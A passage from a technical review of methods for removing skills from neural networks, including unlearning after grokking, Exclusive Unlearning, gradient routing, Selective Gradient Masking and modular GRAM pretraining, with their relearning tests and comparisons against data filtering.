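| After grokking, after unlearning | 80.4% | 99.4% | 80.9% |

The last row is close to what a network retrained without those images should achieve. Such a network would still recognise many of them, because it would have learned the two classes from other pictures. In the grokked network, unlearning removed the advantage that the forgotten images had over new ones and changed little else. Before grokking, unlearning had little effect on anything.

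Liang and Li explain the difference through gradients. If $g_f$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the loss on the forget and retain sets, a small step of gradient ascent on the forget set changes the loss on the retain set by about

$$\eta\, g_f\cdot g_r = \eta\,\lVert g_f\rVert\,\lVert g_r\rVert\cos\phi,$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between them. In the ResNet, $\cos\phi$ was 0.999 before grokking and 0.426 afterwards. For gradients of the same length, each step would therefore do less than half as much damage to the retained images.

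They interpret this as a sign that grokking creates modules. In their theory, each example uses any given module with probability $p$, gradients in different modules are perpendicular, and two examples that share a module have gradients with similarity $\rho$ there. The expected similarity between the gradients of two examples is then $p\rho$. With $\rho = 0.9$ and $p = 0.5$, this is 0.45, close to the measured values. But they assumed $\rho$ and chose $p$ to fit those values, so the match does not show that the modules exist. They did not look for modules by deleting neurons.

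Some of Liang and Li's other results look like damage rather than better unlearning. In a test on photographs of house numbers, gradient ascent reduced a grokked network's accuracy on the forgotten images to 6.4%. Liang and Li count this as a success because lower is better on their measure, but a network retrained without those images classified 84.0% of them correctly. Gradient ascent also cut accuracy on the retained images from 100% to 48.5%.

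These experiments mostly concern removing the influence of particular examples, which Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining, and they include no relearning test. They still make it plausible that changing the original training can make later removal easier, which is also the hope behind sparsity penalties. Grokking took five to six times as much training. The training included weight decay, which pushes whole neurons towards zero, so sparsity might have contributed to the change. Liang and Li do not report how many neurons remained active.

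### Forgetting everything except one domain

A forget set can never include every harmful question, which is why Sasaki and colleagues specify only what to keep. Their loss for Exclusive Unlearning is

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\bigl[\log p_\theta(x)\bigr] - (1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{retain}}}\bigl[\log p_\theta(x)\bigr],$$

where $p_\theta(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to a text $x$, and $\beta$ balances forgetting against retention. The first term pushes the model towards random output on text that it writes itself, and the second is ordinary training on the domain to keep.

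Exclusive Unlearning reduced the success rate of one set of jailbroken requests against a 7-billion-parameter model from 29.2% to 0.3%. Ordinary unlearning on 40,000 harmful examples, combined with medical training, raised it to 42.1%. After Exclusive Unlearning, the model's average score on medical multiple-choice questions fell only from 50.6% to 47.5%. Part of the protection came from an added program that returns a fixed refusal whenever the model's output is close to random.

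The method gives little control over what the model retains. The narrowed medical models could still answer many science questions, and Sasaki and colleagues found that the models tended to keep their ability to handle inputs whose internal representations were close to those of medical text. A medical model might therefore also keep knowledge of dangerous biology, which the researchers did not test separately.

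The relearning result for Exclusive Unlearning is a clear case of suppression, even without a model that never had the harmful knowledge for comparison. The 400 ordinary instructions that brought harmful answers back could hardly have taught the model what those answers contained.

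## Assigning skills to removable parameters with labelled data

Unlearning methods start with whatever arrangement of skills ordinary training produced. A sparsity penalty changes that arrangement but doesn't let the experimenter choose which neurons learn each skill. The main alternative is to decide before training which parameters may learn a skill, and to use labels on the training data to control which parameters each example updates. Deleting the assigned parameters should then remove the skill. Boglioni and colleagues used the same idea to test other methods, by planting facts about invented people in known parts of a network.

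### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the general technique. The program runs the network as usual but blocks some of the gradients on the way back. If a layer has activations $a$ and an example has the mask $m$, the next layer receives

$$x = m \odot a + (1-m) \odot \mathrm{stop}(a),$$

where $\mathrm{stop}(a)$ equals $a$ but lets no gradient through. Suppose two neurons have activations of 2 and 3 and the mask is $(0, 1)$. The next layer still receives 2 and 3, but of the two neurons' incoming weights, the example changes only the second neuron's.

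In one experiment on a language model with 303 million parameters, training gradients could reach only one dimension of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18 wherever the next word was "California". That dimension also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the rule applied only to "California".

One method for removing a skill adds neurons to a network before training, routes selected words from forget-set examples to the new neurons, and deletes those neurons afterwards. A few steps of training on the retain set then repair the damage. The method was tested on a small model trained on children's stories, where the forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland.

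When only some of the forest stories were labelled, routing raised the loss on them more than data filtering did, which means discarding the labelled stories and training from scratch on the rest. Routing kept this advantage after retraining on 64 forest stories, but it also raised the loss on other stories. When every forest story was labelled, the filtered model was the most resistant to retraining.

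A larger test was less convincing. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the damage was general. The paper reported that, after retraining, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology text but only 0.03 above on web text. However, the retraining used just two virology examples, repeated ten times. In an online discussion of *Gradient Routing*, the researchers accepted this criticism and reported a fairer test, in which the remaining gap on virology was about 0.1.

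They also tried the method on finished models but could not get it to work. One of them suspected that it is too late to separate concepts once training has fixed how a model represents them.

### Why unlabelled examples follow the labelled ones

Anyone with complete labels could filter the data instead, so the case for routing depends partly on what happens when labels are missing. Suppose half of the forest stories are labelled. Training on these makes the assigned neurons good at predicting words about forests. When the network then trains on an unlabelled forest story, these neurons are active and reduce the error, so the other neurons have less to learn. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption.

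Absorption requires the assigned neurons to help process unlabelled data. DEMix, an older method used for comparison, runs only one module per layer at a time. Unlabelled forest stories went through the general module, which learned from them, so deleting the forest module removed nothing unless every story had a label.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how much knowledge escapes absorption. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the skill to remove, and left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled. After deletion, the model did as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on all the English text and 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage was 0.7%, the ratio of those 965,000 tokens to the 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens the first model had seen. With data filtering, leakage is 100% by definition,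 because the network learns normally from every example the filter misses.

Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but the measured leakage may be too low. Deleting parameters can make some words extremely improbable, which inflates the loss. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their main results but not in the leakage test.

They also compared gradients on Spanish and English text without any masking. The assigned parameters received much stronger gradients from Spanish than from English, as absorption predicts. But the other parameters received gradients of similar size from both languages, so gradient size does not fully explain why so little Spanish leaked into them.

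### Selective Gradient Masking

Gradient routing, as Cloud and colleagues first applied it, blocks gradients at a neuron's output. This disrupts training because it also changes the gradients for earlier layers, and it still lets forget-set examples update the neuron's outgoing weights. Shilov and colleagues' Selective Gradient Masking computes all gradients normally, then discards those for weights that a given example may not change.

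In each transformer block, the experimenter assigns a few attention heads and MLP neurons to the skill to be removed. Training then follows a different rule for each kind of data:

| Data | Running the network | Updating the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget | The whole network runs | Only the assigned parameters change |
| Labelled as retain | The assigned parameters are zero | Only the other parameters change |
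| Unlabelled | The whole network runs | All parameters change |

The rule for retain data trains the rest of the network to work without the assigned parameters, so deleting them should do little damage. The rule for unlabelled data allows absorption. After training, the experimenter deletes the assigned parameters by setting them to zero.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

The main test used a model with 254 million parameters, trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's own classifier labelled 3.7% of the text as biology. In each block, Shilov and colleagues assigned biology one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons. They labelled a tenth of the other text as retain data and left the rest unlabelled, because articles on other subjects often contain some biology.

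They compared the method with a weak filter, which discarded biology articles, and a strict filter, which also discarded articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table gives each model's final loss as a compute penalty, which is the share of the original training compute that an ordinary model could do without and still reach the same loss.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
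|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | About 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | About 95% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Selective Gradient Masking removed slightly more biology than the strict filter and preserved more of the related subjects. At any given loss on general knowledge, it also had a higher loss on biology than either filter. It slowed the learning of general knowledge by 5% or 6% (the paper gives both figures). The filters sped it up, because the compute saved on biology went to more general text.

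To test relearning, Shilov and colleagues trained each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until its loss on biology matched that of an ordinary model. The model edited with RMU, which makes a layer's output useless on forget-set text, needed 13 million biology tokens. The model trained with the weak filter needed 85 million, and the strict-filter and masked models each needed 92 million. The original training data contained about 137 million biology tokens, so the masked model needed about two-thirds of that number to relearn biology.

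The filtered models come close to a network that never had the skill, which is the standard for removal. The masked model might have relearned slowly because it was slightly worse overall. Shilov and colleagues therefore repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at about the same loss on general knowledge as the masked model. The masked model still took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one. But its loss on biology fell faster at the start, which suggests that the deletion had suppressed some of the knowledge rather than removed it.

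However, the masked model had a compute penalty of 85% on biology even before the deletion. Most of the effect came from preventing learning, so the model had little knowledge of biology to remove. That is fine for a developer who only wants a model without biology, but it is a poor demonstration of a removable skill. In a looser version, biology text could also update the word embeddings and the MLP output weights, and the assigned part of each MLP was four times as large. The penalty on biology was then 30% before deletion and 88% after, which is better evidence that a network can learn a skill reasonably well and then lose most of it.

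### One module for each skill

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, aim for a single model that a company can serve with different skills to different users. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds several small MLPs to each layer beside the main one, which they call the core. The output of the layer is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

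where $E_1$ is the core, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and each $m_i$ is 1 if that part is switched on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. To withhold virology from a user, the company switches off the virology module.

Three settings control the training batches:

| Setting | What it controls | Main effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary factor | How often the program samples text from a module's domain | The module learns more |
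| Auxiliary spread | The probability that a batch from a module's domain also updates the core | All skills improve, including those that should disappear when their modules are off |
| Core robustness | The probability that a batch of general text also runs and updates one random module | The core works more consistently with modules on or off, but modules specialise less |

Roland and colleagues report results as compute ratios. They fit a curve $L(s) = A(s + s_0)^{-\alpha}$ to the loss of an ordinary model after $s$ training steps. They find the step at which this curve reaches another model's final loss, and divide it by the step at which it reaches the ordinary model's final loss. If $\alpha = 0.1$ and $s_0$ is negligible, a model with a 5% higher loss has a ratio of $1.05^{-10} = 0.61$, so ordinary training would have reached that loss after 61% of the steps.

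The first experiment used a small model trained on children's stories, with four story topics as the removable skills. In the table, "Relearned" refers to results after a short round of training on the removed topics.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
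| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

LoRA adapters are small additions to the weight matrices. Roland and colleagues trained them on one topic at a time, on top of a frozen model that had seen none of the four topics. MaxEnt trains a finished model to give random output on the forget set. Even the filtered models have a ratio of 0.78 on topics they never saw, because most of what helps to predict a story about aliens also helps with other stories. A perfect removal method would therefore not reach zero here, and GRAM's ratio of 0.77 is about the same as that of filtering.

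### Four specialised domains and larger models

The more realistic test used 800-million-parameter models trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. The removable domains were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, with about 40 million tokens each. Each module was a tenth as wide as the core.

GRAM closely matched data filtering on general text, on the domains it kept and on those it removed. Filtering required a separate model for each of the five combinations of skills, so it used five times as much training compute. The relearning test trained each model on 512 passages from a removed domain, about half a million tokens, repeated up to 200 times. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering, while MaxEnt lost most of its effect. The test covers only a weak attacker, since the passages contain 1.3% of the domain's training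 text.

LoRA adapters did about as well as GRAM in this test, but GRAM had an advantage when several modules were on at once. Its performance on virology stayed the same, whereas adding the other adapters generally made the LoRA model worse.

The difference was bigger when half the training data had no labels. In models with 400 million parameters, the compute ratio on removed domains was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA, which had to treat unlabelled text as general text. GRAM's ratio on general text was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for the other two. Roland and colleagues attribute the result to absorption but have not tested that explanation directly.

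Roland and colleagues also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM performed similarly to filtering at every size, and its performance on the removed domains fell further behind an ordinary model's as size increased. They did only one run at each of the two largest sizes. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's score on the kept domain was unexpectedly high, probably because they had changed how they combined gradients but still sampled the domain's text more often than necessary. The trend for removal is clearer than exactly how much GRAM weakens the skills that stay.

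### Labels, shared foundations and fixed lists

Data filtering has improved too. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes a way to filter single tokens instead of whole documents, so an article can stay in the training data without its medical terms. Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. With token filtering, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

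They also found that a poor classifier can work well if it removes more text, given enough training compute. This weakens the argument that missing labels make routing necessary. Shilov and Roland compared their methods only with filters that remove whole documents or datasets, so nobody knows whether routing would still have an advantage over the better filter.

Missed examples can also make relearning easier. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, small chess models trained on 3% of the replies to check needed a quarter as much later training to learn the skill as models trained on none.

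Even with perfect labels, neither filtering nor routing can remove what a network can work out from the data it is supposed to learn from, which makes it hard to isolate skills that overlap. The same study trained chess models only on games in which no check ever occurred. At the first check in a new game, these models ranked the move actually played as the best legal reply about 65% to 68% of the time, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on all games. The models trained without checks had learned most of what makes a good reply from the rest of chess.

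The study also found that regaining a missing skill takes less data as models improve. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained with almost no examples of the programming language Rust, closed half of its gap in predicting Rust terms with 2.1% of the data that an ordinary model had needed to reach the same level. Roland and colleagues found that larger models resist relearning better, which seems to conflict with this result, but they used a different measure. They gave every model the same half a million tokens and compared it with an ordinary model of its own size, and larger ordinary models know more. The chess and Rust experiments measured how much data a model needs to reach a fixed level of skill.

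Varying GRAM's auxiliary spread shows how sharing and separation conflict. When text from the removable story topics never updated the core, the compute ratio was 0.88 for kept topics and 0.69 for removed ones. When that text always updated the core, the ratios rose to 1.04 and 0.89, and relearning raised the ratio for removed topics to 0.97. Training the core on the removable topics improved it, but some knowledge of those topics remained when their modules were off.

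The experimenter must also decide how large each assigned region should be. Boglioni and colleagues found that their models could not memorise the invented profiles reliably when each group of people had 1% or 2% of the weights, but could with 5%. Separation can also damage the rest of the network. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) used masked gradients to keep repeated text in its own neurons. The network did worse than an ordinary one even before the researchers deleted those neurons, and deleting them hurt performance on new text more the longer the network had trained.

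GRAM can remove only the skills that had a module from the start, so a developer who later discovers another dangerous skill has no module to switch off. Adding modules to cover more skills helps somewhat. With 20 story topics instead of four, a clear gap remained between kept and removed topics, although removal became slightly weaker.

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) gives every source, such as an encyclopedia article, its own pseudo-random set of neurons, so it doesn't need a list of subjects. Switching off an article's set largely removed facts that appeared only in that article and preserved facts that appeared in several. This method is better suited to removing a particular document than a skill, which a model usually learns from many sources.

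### Compared with a group lasso

| Question | Group lasso | Assigned parameters |
|---|---|---|
| What must the experimenter decide in advance? | The groups and the penalty strength, and for narrowing the skill to keep | Every skill to be removable, and the parameters for each |
| Does it need labels? | Narrowing needs examples of the kept skill only | Yes, for at least part of the data |
| What sets the boundaries? | The loss and the penalty, during training | The experimenter, before training |
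| Can it treat a finished model? | Yes | Attempts with gradient routing failed |
| What is the largest test? | About 1 billion parameters, without tests of other skills | 5 billion parameters, with tests of removed skills |
| What is the best evidence of removal? | Failure on a small parity task, with no direct relearning test | Relearning about as slow as in filtered models |

The evidence that skills can be removed is much stronger when labels assign them to parameters. This is partly because researchers chose to run different experiments, and the parity network of Michaud and colleagues could also be given the relearning test. But labels also give the training process information that a penalty does not provide. A group lasso reduces the penalty for sharing a neuron between biology and history, whereas masking prevents labelled biology text from updating the neurons that history uses.

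The group lasso is better when nobody knows the right division beforehand, or when retraining a large model is too expensive. Shi and colleagues found a division between rules in their arithmetic networks that labels could not have revealed, because the experimenter has to choose the regions before using labels.

### Using labels and a penalty together

No published study seems to combine gradient routing with a group lasso, but Cloud and colleagues combined gradient routing with an L1 penalty on activations. Their network compressed images of handwritten digits into an encoding of 32 numbers and reconstructed the images from it. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first half of the encoding and 5 to 9 to the second. To check the separation, they trained a new decoder to reconstruct all ten digits from the second half alone. A high error on 0 to 4 means that the second half contains little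 information about those digits.

| Training | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and penalty | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Penalty without routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Trained on 5–9 only, no penalty | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Trained on 5–9 only, with penalty | 0.27 | 0.11 |

The first two rows also include a penalty on correlations between the halves, which helped but was not essential. Routing without any penalty failed to separate the digits. The second half could reconstruct either all of them or none, depending on how the researchers set up the decoders. In the online discussion of *Gradient Routing*, they explain that digits share many features, such as the curves in a 3 and an 8, so a network that learns one set of digits can also represent the others.

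The last two rows provide the control that is missing from the group lasso narrowing experiments. Training on 5 to 9 alone left the network able to represent every digit, and adding a sparsity penalty removed most of the information about 0 to 4. The new decoder had examples of 0 to 4 to learn from, so the network was missing information about these digits, not only labels for them. However, the penalty acted on activations instead of groups of weights, and the result may not hold in larger networks. When Cloud and colleagues split the features of a CIFAR-100 classifier in the same way, accuracy fell significantly. A brief check suggested that routing caused both the separation and the loss of accuracy, and that the penalty only increased the separation.

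A group lasso might still help by choosing the size of each module. The experimenter could start with large modules and let the penalty delete the neurons that their skills do not need. However, each module trains rarely, so a penalty applied at every step could remove all of a module's neurons before it learns anything. If only one batch in 100 updates a module, the loss gradient on that batch has to be 100 times as strong as the penalty to keep a neuron in place, at least in plain gradient descent. Applying the penalty only on the steps that train the module would avoid this, and would be easy in GRAM because it already uses a separate optimiser for each module.
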